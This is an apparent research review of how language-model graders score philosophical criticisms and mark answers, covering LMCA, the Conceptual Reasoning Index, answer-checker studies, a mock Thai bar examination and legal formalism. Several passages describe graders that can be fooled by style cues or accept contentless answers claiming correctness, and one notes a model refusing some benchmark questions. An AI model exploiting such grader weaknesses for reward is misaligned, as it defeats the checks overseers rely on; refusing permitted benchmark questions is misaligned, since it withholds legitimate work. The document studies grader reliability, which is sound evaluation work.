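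Getting the level of the scores right was harder still. Only a few frontier models had a lower mean squared error on the overall score than a rule that gives every criticism the dataset's average, a little over 0.3. Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Better ranking also didn't guarantee more accurate scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked criticisms better than GPT-4o, with an error of 0.118 against 0.146, but had a slightly higher custom weighted loss, 0.375 against 0.365. Anyone who relies on a grader's absolute score, for example by discarding every criticism below 0.5, should first check it against some expert ratings.

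Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers, made little difference to ranking error. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models, each with one version that used extended reasoning and one that didn't. The reasoning version's error was lower in six pairs, higher in three and the same in one. The largest decrease was 0.015 and the largest increase 0.014, both small compared with the margins of error. The prompt asked every model to think step by step, so the versions without extended reasoning did some reasoning too.

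This is a little surprising if graders typically fail by concluding too hastily. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that developers train extended reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to verify, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophical arguments. These models are more than a year old, and the finding may not hold for current ones.

Experts still agreed with one another more than GPT-5 agreed with them. On 209 criticisms that Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper had both rated, Oesterheld's ratings had a custom weighted loss of 0.139 against Cooper's original ratings, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5's. Two other experts' ratings were also closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were.

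### Could a grader score well on style alone?

Style and quality are correlated in LMCA. The model-written criticisms are disproportionately weak, while the team's own long criticisms, which have a recognisable style, are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could do well on the dataset "in meaningless ways" by using these differences. For example, a grader that had learned only to mark down machine-sounding prose would probably beat random guessing without following the arguments.

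It is unclear how much of GPT-5's advantage over random scores this could explain. The way the model-written criticisms were selected works against the shortcut to some extent, since criticisms that had divided or fooled the best judges presumably didn't look obviously bad.

Leaving out the model-written criticisms can remove part of the cue. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) tests models as raters on 763 human-written criticisms of 287 target texts from LMCA. Each model sees a condensed version of the rubric and returns all seven scores. The researchers then use the custom weighted loss to compare these scores with a reference rater's. A grader can't score better on this subset by distinguishing human from model writing, although it could still learn to favour the LMCA team's style.

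Another way to test whether graders judge substance is to reword the criticisms. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* found that a fine-tuned grader still outperformed the original model on rewritten criticisms, so style can't account for all of its improvement.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026 the LMCA team, now at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and working with Anthropic, combined LMCA with two other tests in the Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI). LMCA makes up 60% of the index and is the only part that involves grading criticisms. The other two parts, at 20% each, measure different kinds of reasoning:

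- ACCoRD tests whether a model's answers are logically consistent. For example, a model shouldn't consider it more likely that A and B are both true than that A is true. The index uses 567 such constraints that the researchers checked by hand.
- DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory. As Epoch AI, a research group, explains, they concern situations in which an agent's choice is evidence of what similar agents will do, such as copies of itself.

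The LMCA score no longer uses the ranking error. According to Epoch AI, it is now 100 times the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings. This correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 1 meaning a perfect linear match and 0 meaning no linear relationship. Like the ranking error, it doesn't change if a grader is harsher or more lenient by a constant amount. But it is calculated across all the criticisms at once, so a 0.9 for the premise 1 criticism would now lower a grader's score even if the grader gave the better criticism 0.95.

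GPT-5's 0.080 has no direct equivalent on the new scale, where higher is now better. The dataset has grown since the 2025 paper, and the model's ratings are now compared with the average of several experts' ratings where one is available. The 2025 ranking used only Emery Cooper's ratings.

A perfect grader would not reach 100, because the experts' ratings contain some noise. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between experts that the best possible ratings would score about 85 on LMCA. The other two tests have ceilings of about 100, which puts the ceiling for the whole index at 91.

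Claude Opus 5 had the highest CRI score as of August 10, 2026, at 73.6 ± 2.1. ACCoRD and DTBench can contribute at most 40 points combined, so at least 33.6 must come from LMCA, which implies an LMCA score of at least 56. Cooper and colleagues describe even the highest LMCA score as well below the ceiling of 85. DTBench has little room left for improvement, since Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of its questions correctly.

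Fable 5 did better than Opus 5 on many outside benchmarks but not on the index, so the index's ranking doesn't simply follow general ability. The comparison is imperfect because Fable 5 refused some questions and the researchers used Opus 5's answers for those.

The team also uses LMCA to test how well models write criticisms. One model writes a new criticism of a text, and another grades it after seeing the rubric and the existing criticisms of that text with their expert scores. Cooper and colleagues describe the grades as fairly accurate. Grading this way is easier than grading from a short prompt, because the grader can see how the experts scored similar points about the same text.

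CRI scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. If LMCA scores keep improving as they have, Cooper and colleagues loosely expect them to start levelling off near the ceiling around August 2027.

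## Do graders also confuse wording with meaning when they mark answers?

Studies of answer marking can isolate mistakes about wording better than LMCA can, because the grader has a reference answer. The grader only has to decide whether the response means the same as the reference, not solve the problem itself. When it rejects a correct response, the cause is often a difference in wording or notation. Developers use these verdicts as rewards in training, so researchers have measured errors in marking answers much more often than errors in judging criticisms. The results are only indirect evidence about how graders judge criticisms, because criticisms rarely come with a reference.

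### From matching strings to checking equivalence

The simplest checkers compare characters. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an exact-match checker that rejects "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours". Word-overlap scores, such as BLEU for translations (2002) and ROUGE for summaries (2004), count the words or short phrases that two texts share. On a simple count of shared words, "180 minutes" scores zero, while the wrong answer "3 minutes" gets half marks for the "3".

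Exact matching is old but still in use. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses it to mark answers to HotPotQA, a set of factual questions, but uses a language model to mark several other question sets.

Most rule-based checkers for mathematics parse formulas rather than only comparing strings, so they can recognise that 1/2 equals 0.5. Huang and colleagues tested three such programs, one of them based mainly on string matching, on answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. Over 99% of the answers that the programs accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. One of the more advanced programs rejected 53% of correct answers to general science questions. The programs also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, because stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers the rules are less likely to cover.

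Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, took 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had marked wrong and had two language models mark them again. Both models judged 38.5% of these answers correct. This is a share of the rejected answers, not the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. The most common cause of these disagreements was ordinary language in the response or the reference. Formatting, such as a missing space, came next, followed by notation, such as an interval where the reference has an inequality.

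### Do language models do better?

Language models recognise many correct answers that rule-based checkers reject. Huang and colleagues gave several small models only answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. The best general-purpose model recognised 59% of the correct answers among them, and the best model trained for checking recognised 86%. These were hard cases, so the models would presumably have missed a smaller share of correct answers in an ordinary sample.

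*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested checkers on a full range of answers to 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The most accurate general-purpose model, Qwen3-14B, rejected about 6% of correct answers overall and 20% of those in mathematics. Four models trained specifically as checkers rejected 11–15% overall and 35–46% in mathematics.

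Accuracy alone can hide a change in a grader's strictness. Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B rejected 9% of correct mathematics answers when they limited it to a verdict of a few words, and 41% when they let it write at length. Its accuracy in mathematics was 78% both times, because it also accepted far fewer wrong answers when it wrote at length.

Studies from 2026 also disagree about which error is more common. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model grader rejected 15% of the answers to legal questions that people had accepted, but accepted only 3% of those that people had rejected. Some of the answers the grader rejected were consistent with the facts but less specific than it required. That could be literal reading, or just a stricter standard for a complete answer.

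*SLMJury* (2026) found the opposite pattern in its three best small graders, where 60–65% of errors were wrong acceptances. The wrong rejections included correct mathematical solutions in unusual notation. In *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language benchmark, both graders erred mainly by misjudging whether an answer kept the reference's core meaning. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, approved a wrong answer in a third of its 96 errors.

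*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) reports the lowest rate of wrong rejection. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten points each. It rejected only 0.1% of the points that were present but accepted 10.4% of those that were absent. Zhu had built the answers from the checklists, so the points that were present probably had much the same wording as the checklist, which makes this a weak test of paraphrase. The wrong acceptances may be more informative, because Zhu had replaced many of the absent points with a sentence that made a different claim about the same subject, and the grader may have accepted these sentences because the subject matched.

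Some graders accept answers with no content. Huang and colleagues took 471 mathematics problems and replaced the answers with text such as a single bracket, or an opening in which the writer claims to know that the answer is correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted about 30% of each kind. The much larger general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B accepted 0.4% of the brackets and 1.3% of the openings. Both models are old, and a current frontier model would probably reject these answers, but the experiment shows that a grader can accept varied wording without checking the meaning.

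Grader prompts often include explicit instructions to be flexible. One in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) tells the model to accept equivalent expressions, names and units, which would cover "180 minutes". But Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *CompassVerifier* that if a question asks for a simplified expression, an unsimplified one is wrong even though it has the same value. The grader therefore also needs to know what the question was meant to test.

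### A correct claim in two halves

A grader can understand every sentence and still give the wrong score if the marking scheme divides up the meaning badly. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) took arguments from encyclopedia articles on three moral theories and asked twelve models to supply either the conclusion from the premises or the premises from the conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses by comparing each claim in a response with each claim in the reference, and its matches determined an F1 score.

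One reference claim began "deception and breaking promises are wrong". Models often split a claim like this into two, one about deception and one about promises. Both are correct, and together they express the whole claim. But the grader looked for a single claim that matched the reference, found none, and gave the response a zero.

Kierans and colleagues describe this as a frequent problem but don't report how much it lowered the scores. The grader also agreed only moderately with a human rater (Cohen's kappa of about 0.52). In a follow-up, they told five newer models how many premises the reference contained, and Claude Opus 4.5's score for recovering premises rose from 0.51 to 0.66. So at least part of the original shortfall came from how models divided and counted their claims, rather than a failure to understand the arguments.

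The same thing could happen when a grader compares criticisms with an expert's list of flaws. Suppose the expert wrote, "The sample is small and unrepresentative," and a critic makes one comment about the sample's size and another about who is in it. The critic has found the whole flaw, but a grader that requires one comment to match the entire entry would give no credit for either. To credit the critic, the grader would have to consider the comments together.

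### The Thai bar examination

Graders of longer answers have to decide whether a writer must name a rule or only reason in line with it. For *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) held a mock Thai bar examination with three essay questions on partnership and company law. The candidates were eight language models and 42 law students and practitioners, and the examiners didn't know that models were taking part.

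Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council each marked the same 15 answers from five candidates, and 26 language models then marked them too. Every examiner and model was given the question, the official marking regulation, the official answer and the candidate's answer.

If a candidate reaches the correct result, the regulation bases the mark out of 10 on the quality of the reasoning.

| Reasoning behind a correct result | Marks |
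|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 |
| Good | 7–8 |
| Very good | 9–10 |

The regulation doesn't define these categories any further. In particular, it doesn't specify how to mark an answer that reaches the right result without naming the legal provision that decides the case.

Three answers to the second question had this gap. In that question, a company replaces its directors and registers the change. Before the official gazette publishes it, two of the former directors buy 20 refrigerators in the company's name and keep them. The task is to decide whether the seller can make the company pay.

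According to the official answer, the company must pay. Section 1023 of the Civil and Commercial Code would normally let the company rely on the registered change and argue that the buyers had no authority. But Section 1023/1 prevents this when the other party acted in good faith, and the seller had no reason to know about the change.

In the study's main example, the candidate also concludes that the company must pay. The candidate argues that outsiders can't be presumed to know of an unpublished change and that buying refrigerators was within the company's business, but never mentions Section 1023/1. The examiners gave the answer 1, 7 and 8 out of 10.

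The marks for the other two disputed answers were similar. The table also includes the three models that Akarajaradwong and colleagues studied most closely.

| Grader | Main example | Second disputed answer | Third disputed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
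| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |

A model can accept a point even when a name is missing or incorrect. All three models noticed that the main example lacked the section number and took marks off for it, but they still rated the reasoning as acceptable. By contrast, the grader that marked the invented criticism about displaced jobs rejected it because it could find no "cost-benefit analysis".

Examiner A objected to the legal argument as well as to a missing section number, so it would be too simple to call A's marks literal and the others substantive. In the main example, A complained that the candidate omitted the section and also "does not articulate the good-faith exception". The candidate's point about publication is only part of that exception, and the answer doesn't discuss whether the seller acted in good faith. Examiner A wrote that the second disputed answer "reaches the right conclusion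 by a wrong route".

The models may even have read more into the answers than the candidates wrote. Gemini's comment on the main example credits the candidate with good-faith reasoning and with support from Sections 1022 and 1023. But the published translation, meant to preserve the original citations, cites only Section 66, on a company's purpose. Claude's comment on the second disputed answer credits the candidate with relying on Section 1023/1, while Gemini's notes that the candidate didn't name it. The models had the official answer, so they could easily have filled in the missing steps themselves.

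### Which reading do most models share?

Akarajaradwong and colleagues grouped the 26 models by their average mark on the three disputed answers. They counted an average of at least 5 as close to the generous reading of examiners B and C, and an average of 3 or less as close to examiner A's strict reading. By this rule, 22 models were generous, three were in between and one was strict.

Sixteen of the 22 averaged between 6 and 8, the range that examiners B and C used, while four averaged slightly less and two slightly more. The one strict model, GPT-5.4 Nano, gave 1, 0.5 and 5.5, so it followed examiner A's strict reading on only two of the three answers, and no model followed it on all three.

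A generous mark doesn't show that a model followed the generous examiners' reasoning. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the disputed answers 7.5 to 8 but commented that the reasoning in those answers was wrong or incomplete. It apparently marked only the final result, a much cruder approach than examiner B's judgement that the main example contained the missing section "implicitly".

The agreement figures cover different sets of answers, so interpreting them takes some care. They are measured with Krippendorff's alpha, where a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

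| Answers included | Three examiners | Three closely studied models |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| The five answers to the second question | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| The ten answers to the other questions | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The 12 answers left after removing the three disputed ones | 0.73 | 0.79 |

The five contested answers mentioned in the study's abstract are the full set of answers to the second question. Only three of them reach the correct result without the decisive section, and the count of 22 out of 26 models is based on those three alone. The headline figures of 0.36 and 0.77 cover all 15 answers.

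These figures are imprecise because there were so few answers. The 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.71 for the examiners and from 0.54 to 0.91 for the three models. The three models also agreed with one another more than models in general did, since alpha for the 22 generous models was 0.56.

The three models agreed partly because they all had the same official answer. Without it, their alpha fell from 0.77 to 0.47. Graders of criticisms usually have no official answer, so they may agree less.

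### The problem with choosing a grader by agreement

Developers often choose the grader that agrees best with a panel of experts. This would work reasonably well for most of the Thai answers, because the examiners gave them similar marks, but it would favour whichever reading most examiners held on the disputed ones.

In the main example, the examiners' marks of 1, 7 and 8 average 5.3, a mark that none of them gave. The three closely studied models gave 5.5 or 6, so they look almost perfect against the average. A grader that shared examiner A's reading would give 1 and look badly wrong, even though the regulation allows that reading. If the Bar Council later ruled that candidates must state the good-faith exception, the grader with the best agreement score would be too generous to these answers.

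The same risk exists for criticisms because LMCA also averages experts' ratings, though discussion among its raters should make such splits less common. Akarajaradwong and colleagues suggest comparing graders with each defensible human reading separately. Someone choosing a grader could then see that most models mark more like examiners B and C, and decide whether they want that standard.

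## Why would a capable model read literally?

Most models in the mock Thai bar examination gave credit despite a missing section number, so a grader that rejects a sound criticism over its wording may be able to do better. Researchers have proposed several reasons why a model might still judge by the wording. They mostly studied essays, court cases and everyday rules, so their findings apply only indirectly to criticisms.

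### Conventions that the rubric leaves out

People who mark similar work for a long time tend to develop a shared sense of what each score means, and may not write all of it down. A grader given only the written criterion has little to interpret it by except the exact words.

The essay scores in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* fit this account. Learners of English wrote the essays, and each criterion had five levels. The human scores fell in the top two levels 36.3% of the time, while none of the five judges in the main comparison used those levels more than 4.2% of the time. Three judges were LLMs from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The other two were versions of Jev, a "decision model" that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text.

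The five judges matched the human score exactly between 13% and 30% of the time. Picking a level at random would match it 20% of the time, and four of the judges did worse than that, so their errors must have run mostly in one direction.

Rounding exaggerates the gap somewhat. The researchers averaged the raters' scores and rounded halves up, so a 3 and a 4 became a 4. Nearly half the averages ended in .5, so rounding raised the human scores by about a quarter of a level on average. But the three LLMs also gave lower scores than the raters on five other sets of texts, including dialogues and answers to questions. Neither more reasoning nor a more expensive model from the same company changed that.

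One possible cause is the label "native-like" on the top level of the grammar scale. A rater used to learners' essays might award that level to a very good essay with a few slips, whereas a model that reads the label literally might expect none. The researchers suggest replacing the label with a description of observable features, or showing the models a sample essay for each level. They also suggest giving the same criteria to untrained people. If those people scored as low as the models, the problem would probably be the written criteria, but if they scored like the raters, it would more likely be the models.

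The written criteria can't have been too thin for every model. Perplexity's Decider, a second decision model, received the same criteria, and one version of it matched the human score 51.0% of the time, about as often as the human raters matched one another (51.4%). The Decider's training data include human ratings from another benchmark, and it may have learned from such data how generous raters usually are, but the researchers call the result unexplained.

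Literal reading is one of several possible causes that the study's data can't separate. Jev's developer warns that the model may read scope and negation literally. But the three LLMs had instructions to pay attention to both and still scored low, so that kind of literal reading is unlikely to fully explain the low scores.

Criticisms depend on conventions. Reviewers who write "there is no sensitivity analysis" usually mean that there is none for the result that matters, and they expect the reader to know this. A grader without that convention could interpret every word correctly and still accept a sensitivity analysis of the discount rate as a refutation, even if it doesn't test that result. The same grader might be able to apply the convention once someone explained it.

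### Following the law whatever the outcome

Another possibility is that models apply rules rigidly. Legal scholars call judges formalists if they follow legal rules and precedents even when the outcome seems wrong, and realists if other considerations also affect their decisions. Deciding a lawsuit is a different task from grading a criticism, so experiments on formalism may suggest how graders behave but don't measure it.

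In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) took an experiment previously run on 31 US federal judges and repeated it with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The case was an appeal by an army chief convicted of aiding war crimes. The experiment varied whether the precedent favoured upholding or reversing the conviction, and whether the defendant showed regret or mocked the court. When the precedent favoured upholding a sympathetic defendant's conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs. About 40% of the judges did the same, as did 91% of law students in a related study.

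There were few judges, and they could lawfully decline to follow the precedent. GPT-4o read summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment because the full texts were too long for it, so it may have missed details that the judges saw. Still, it responded to the precedent and largely ignored the defendant's character.

The second experiment involved a more ordinary dispute. A passenger sues her friend, the driver, after a crash, and the court values her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law caps her recovery for this at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap. The friends both live in one of these states and crash in the other, and a court in a third state must choose which law applies.

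A court in Wyoming must apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Lawyers call this a rule because it leaves little to judgement. A court in South Dakota must apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Lawyers call this a standard because someone has to decide which relationships are significant. The experiment treated the state where both friends live as the correct answer.

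Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, ran GPT-5 on this case 200 times, and it gave the designers' answer every time. The 61 federal judges who took part in the original experiment gave it 52% of the time. Sympathy for either party made no clear difference to GPT-5 or the judges, but the judges seem to have disliked the cap. They applied it in 31% of their cases, although the law called for it in 46%.

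Some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate. Posner and Saran aren't certain that South Dakota law requires the designers' answer, and a judge may have used the discretion a standard allows. The 52% therefore measures agreement with one view of the law.

More importantly for graders, GPT-5's formalism wasn't literal reading. Nobody can match the phrase "most significant relationship" to a fact in the case by comparing words, so GPT-5 had to work out from precedents and legal commentary what the phrase meant for two friends on a car journey. It ignored whether the result seemed fair to the injured passenger. A grader that treated criticisms the same way might do what most people would want, which is to work out exactly what a critic meant without letting the critic's rudeness, or whether the paper deserved to be published, affect its verdict.

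Formalism also varies between models. GPT-4o, which had followed precedent closely in the war-crimes case, avoided the damages cap much as the judges did. The newest reasoning models followed the law most consistently, and Gemini 3 Pro also reached 100%. Some older models without extended reasoning followed it slightly less consistently than the judges.

Posner and Saran suggest that developers may have trained models to respect the rule of law, or that the models may have learned the "official story" judges tell about their own decisions. In the war-crimes experiment, sympathy affected the judges' verdicts, but their written reasons never mentioned it. A model that learned judging from such texts would learn little beyond the rules. Something similar might be true of peer review if reviewers seldom write down the conventions they rely on, but that is speculation.

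### What happens when the instructions change?

A larger study, *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), tested whether such rigidity depends on what a model is told to do. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Its six experiments produced about 50,000 decisions on short cases in which a legal rule conflicted with a just outcome.

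In Katz and Zamir's study, people weighed law against justice, but the models mostly didn't. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in the reasons they gave, and when told to decide by what was just, they disregarded the legal rules.

The models became somewhat less formalistic when prompted to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would decide instead of deciding for themselves. Even then, they remained far more rigid than people. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents had little effect.

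These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may balance the two considerations better. But the finding suggests that a model can attend to either consideration, and that its instructions determine which one. By analogy, a grader told to check a criticism's wording might read too literally and neglect the concern, while an equally capable grader told to find the concern might over-read and neglect what the critic wrote.

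### The letter and the purpose of a rule

In the experiments on judges, sympathy and dislike of the outcome came from outside the law. But a rule's purpose is part of what the rule means, and models do respond to it.

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) ran five experiments on 13 models in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*. In one example, a restaurant bans dogs so that unruly pets don't disturb customers. A blind man who brings in a well-trained guide dog breaks the text of the rule but doesn't defeat its purpose. A man who brings in a naughty monkey defeats the purpose without breaking the text. The model reads a short account of each case and rates how strongly it agrees that the person broke the rule.

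Every model took both text and purpose into account, as people did. This also held for new cases that the researchers wrote after the first four models' training data ended, so those models can't simply have memorised the answers. In a later experiment, the average ratings of four newer models correlated closely with people's (a median of about 0.91 across prompts and rating scales).

However, text counted for more than purpose. Claude 3 Opus judged that someone had broken the rule in 89–98% of cases where they broke only its text, depending on the instructions, and in 18–24% of cases where they defeated only its purpose. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rates were closer together, at 54–70% and 46–49%. People also gave more weight to the text, so a preference for wording isn't unique to models.

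These findings don't contradict the evidence of formalism, because the tasks differ in what competes with the legal text.

| Study | What the model reads | What competes with the rule | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posner and Saran | Full case materials, with briefs and precedents | Sympathy, or dislike of the outcome | Decide the case as a judge |
| Katz and Zamir | A short case | Justice in the particular case | Follow the law or do justice, as instructed |
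| Nunes and colleagues | A rule, its purpose and one incident | The rule's own purpose | Rate whether someone broke the rule |

The study of everyday rules is the closest of the three analogies, because a criticism's underlying concern is more like a rule's purpose than like sympathy for a party. The study gives some reason to think that models can read criticisms substantively.

But its design made this easy, because the researchers told the models the purpose of each rule in one sentence and the whole case took only a few lines. A critic who writes "there is no sensitivity analysis" doesn't add that the analysis should show how far to trust the figure of 400 jobs. The grader has to infer that purpose and then search a long report with it in mind. A model that is good at applying stated purposes could still fail to infer one.

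### One verdict from an ambiguous sentence

Graders usually have to return a single score or label, even when a sentence has several reasonable readings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* calls this problem "ambiguity collapse", in which a model settles on one interpretation of a term that allows several, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally work out or contest its meaning.

The term covers both ambiguity in the narrow sense and vagueness. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it could refer to physical or emotional harm, among other kinds. "Tall" is vague because it has one meaning but no exact minimum height. Defining a term more carefully can remove the ambiguity but leave the vagueness. The criticism "there is no sensitivity analysis" has both problems. It could mean that the report has no such section or that the section doesn't test the main result, and the second reading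 doesn't specify how much testing would be enough.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* attributes the pressure to settle on one reading partly to training that rewards confident answers and penalises hedging, and partly to applications that require a single label. In one of its examples, a US judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The model answered yes without qualification, but it answered no with other prompts.

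The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often graders settle on one reading. It also leaves open which reading a model will choose. In one study it discusses, several judge models applied the same broad principles to the same scenarios and often disagreed, including in 85% of scenarios about what benefits humanity. If each model settled on one reading, they evidently didn't all settle on the same one. On the disputed Thai answers, most models chose the more generous reading. Ambiguity collapse can therefore explain why a grader's verdict shows no sign of doubt, but it would explain a confident over-reading just as well as a confident literal one.

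Some other cause must favour the wording, and one candidate is the need to justify the verdict. A grader can reject the sensitivity criticism by quoting the section's title, but to uphold it, the grader has to explain why varying a discount rate can't affect a count of jobs. The NeurIPS checker must quote the paper before refuting a criticism, which might draw it to passages that match the critic's wording. Nobody has compared its verdicts with and without this rule, so this is a guess.

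Inconsistent verdicts can at least reveal that the wording is open to more than one reading, which a single verdict would not show. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes a content-moderation system that judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people who write the policy, since the policy may need clarifying.

### Training on problems with checkable answers

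The last explanation is conjecture. Extended reasoning barely helped on LMCA, and Cooper and colleagues guessed that this was because training on mathematics and coding doesn't carry over to philosophical arguments. The explanation here extends that guess.

Such training could lead to literal reading in two ways. It might fail to teach models how to judge an argument, leaving them to rely on surface cues such as matching phrases. Or it might encourage literalness, because good mathematics problems are worded exactly and a model that answers a slightly different question, however sensible, earns no reward. A model that carried this habit of exact reading over to criticisms would treat a critic's loose phrase as if it were precise.

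The evidence doesn't clearly favour either version. The newest reasoning models followed the law most strictly in the car-accident case, which might suggest that training in reasoning makes models more rigid. But those models differ from older ones in many other ways, and following the law isn't the same as reading literally.

Nunes and colleagues tested reasoning more directly by running five recent models at low, medium and high effort on everyday rules. For three of them, including GPT-5.5, effort made no detectable difference. The other two, Claude Sonnet 5 and the open model GPT-OSS 120B, leaned somewhat more towards purpose at higher effort, which is the opposite of what the second version predicts. But in the few reasoning traces the researchers could inspect, the models tended to argue from the text even when someone had followed a rule's wording but defeated its purpose. The models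 didn't produce these traces reliably.

Changing how long a model reasons also doesn't change what it learned in training. A proper test of the conjecture would compare two versions of the same model, only one of them trained on problems with checkable answers, using criticisms whose wording and underlying concern support different verdicts.

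## When is the literal reading the right one?

Reading literally is often a good habit for a model grader. The grader has only the critic's words and the target text to go on, and the further it moves from those words, the more its verdict depends on what it would have said itself. In the rubric for LMCA, the set of expert-rated criticisms of mostly philosophical arguments, Cooper and colleagues ask raters to read both texts "somewhat literally, with minimal interpretation".

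### LMCA's rules of interpretation

In one example, a text claims only that single transferable vote (voters rank the candidates) resists tactical voting better than first-past-the-post (the candidate with the most votes wins). A critic replies that single transferable vote is more likely to elect extreme candidates. People who make the text's claim usually favour single transferable vote, and the reply would be a fair point against someone who does. But the text never concludes that single transferable vote is better overall, so the criticism scores zero for centrality, which measures how much the text depends on the claims under attack.

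A single word can matter as much. In another of the rubric's examples, the target text argues that the ability to remember everything makes AI agents "potentially very dangerous", and a critic describes an agent that remembers a lot and is harmless. This refutes the claim that such a memory always makes an agent dangerous, but the text said only "potentially". The criticism gets a fairly high score for strength and a very low one for centrality. A grader that read only for the gist would probably miss that the criticism addresses a different claim, because it would see one side calling AI memory dangerous and the other denying it.

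The word "somewhat" also matters. Raters should not lower the centrality score when a critic misdescribes the target text but argues against something the text does contain. The invented criticism about displaced jobs would therefore keep its centrality score despite its wrong label, even under a rubric that favours literal reading.

When the target text is ambiguous, raters should mainly consider the plausible interpretation under which the criticism is weakest. If two interpretations are equally plausible and the criticism refutes only one, it gets a very low score. If the interpretation it refutes is much more plausible than the other, the score falls in between.

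This rule is hard on critics. Suppose the consultants' claim that their programme "creates 400 jobs" could equally mean that it puts 400 people to work or that total employment rises by 400. The criticism about displaced jobs applies only to the second meaning, so it would score very low, and the consultants would benefit from having written vaguely. A critic can avoid this by addressing both meanings. Still, someone deciding whether to fund the programme would want to know about the displaced jobs either way, so the rule is better for testing whether a criticism refutes a text than for finding things to fix.

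Some criticisms fail because they are "priced in", meaning that anyone who would write the target text must already know the point and could accept it without changing their mind. If the text recommends a policy because of one advantage, the reply that the policy "could have other downsides" scores zero for strength unless the critic names a downside. The same reply would deserve a higher score if the text had said that we should adopt every policy with that advantage, because the author would then seem to have overlooked that such a policy could have other downsides. A criticism gets the same credit whether it surprises the rater or had occurred to them on first reading the text.

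The rubric is equally strict about criticisms with no content of their own. If a text calls 10% of people "not many" and the critic replies that 10% is quite a lot, the critic has to give a reason to earn more than a low score. An appeal to what most philosophers believe adds nothing to a criticism's strength. Raters should treat a complaint that the text ignores "the nuanced complexities of the issue" as dead weight unless the critic identifies one of those complexities.

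A grader that filled in the reasons missing from a criticism would reward critics for leaving them out. Graders are already too generous to weak criticisms. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, an untrained grader gave 0.9 or more to 29% of very weak model-written criticisms and to 10% of equally weak human-written ones, though the result doesn't show how often these high scores came from reading too much into the criticism.

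### Where the experts disagreed

One might expect literal reading to make raters agree, since they all see the same words. An exercise by Cooper and colleagues shows how far this is true. Four people rated 52 criticisms of 19 target texts, a fifth rated the first 43, and a sixth rated the first 23, all without seeing each other's ratings. They then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings, or eight to nine minutes per criticism, discussing their differences and revising their scores. They were told to change a score only for reasons to do with the criticism itself, not just because others disagreed.

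LMCA's custom weighted loss combines the gaps between two sets of scores. On this measure, the raters' initial ratings were 0.081 to 0.127 away from the average of everyone's final ratings, their own final ratings were 0.058 to 0.069 away, and those of GPT-5, the best model at the time, were 0.169 away. In nearly all the large disagreements, the raters ended up within 0.3 of each other. They also largely agreed on the strength of one criticism even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true.

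These figures make the raters look slightly better than they should, because each person's final scores are part of the average. People who talk for hours may also converge for social reasons, whatever their instructions. But Emery Cooper's ratings suggest that much of the early disagreement came from haste. She rechecked most of her scores before she saw anyone else's, and this alone reduced their distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult the best model graders' verdicts while rechecking, but these seemed to help much less than looking again.

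Large initial disagreements between raters most often arose because they interpreted the target text or the criticism differently, or disagreed about how much detail a critic must supply. So the instruction to read literally did not give everyone the same reading. Cooper and colleagues describe a target text arguing that choosing a deaf embryo in fertility treatment is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critic objects on the basis of "person-affecting" views, on which an act is wrong only if it is worse for some particular person. By this standard the choice harms nobody, because a different embryo would have become a different person. Many people find such views appealing, which makes the objection look strong. But a rater who knows the standard arguments against them might want the critic to answer those first. The critic's words are clear, so reading them more literally would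 not settle how much the critic needs to say.

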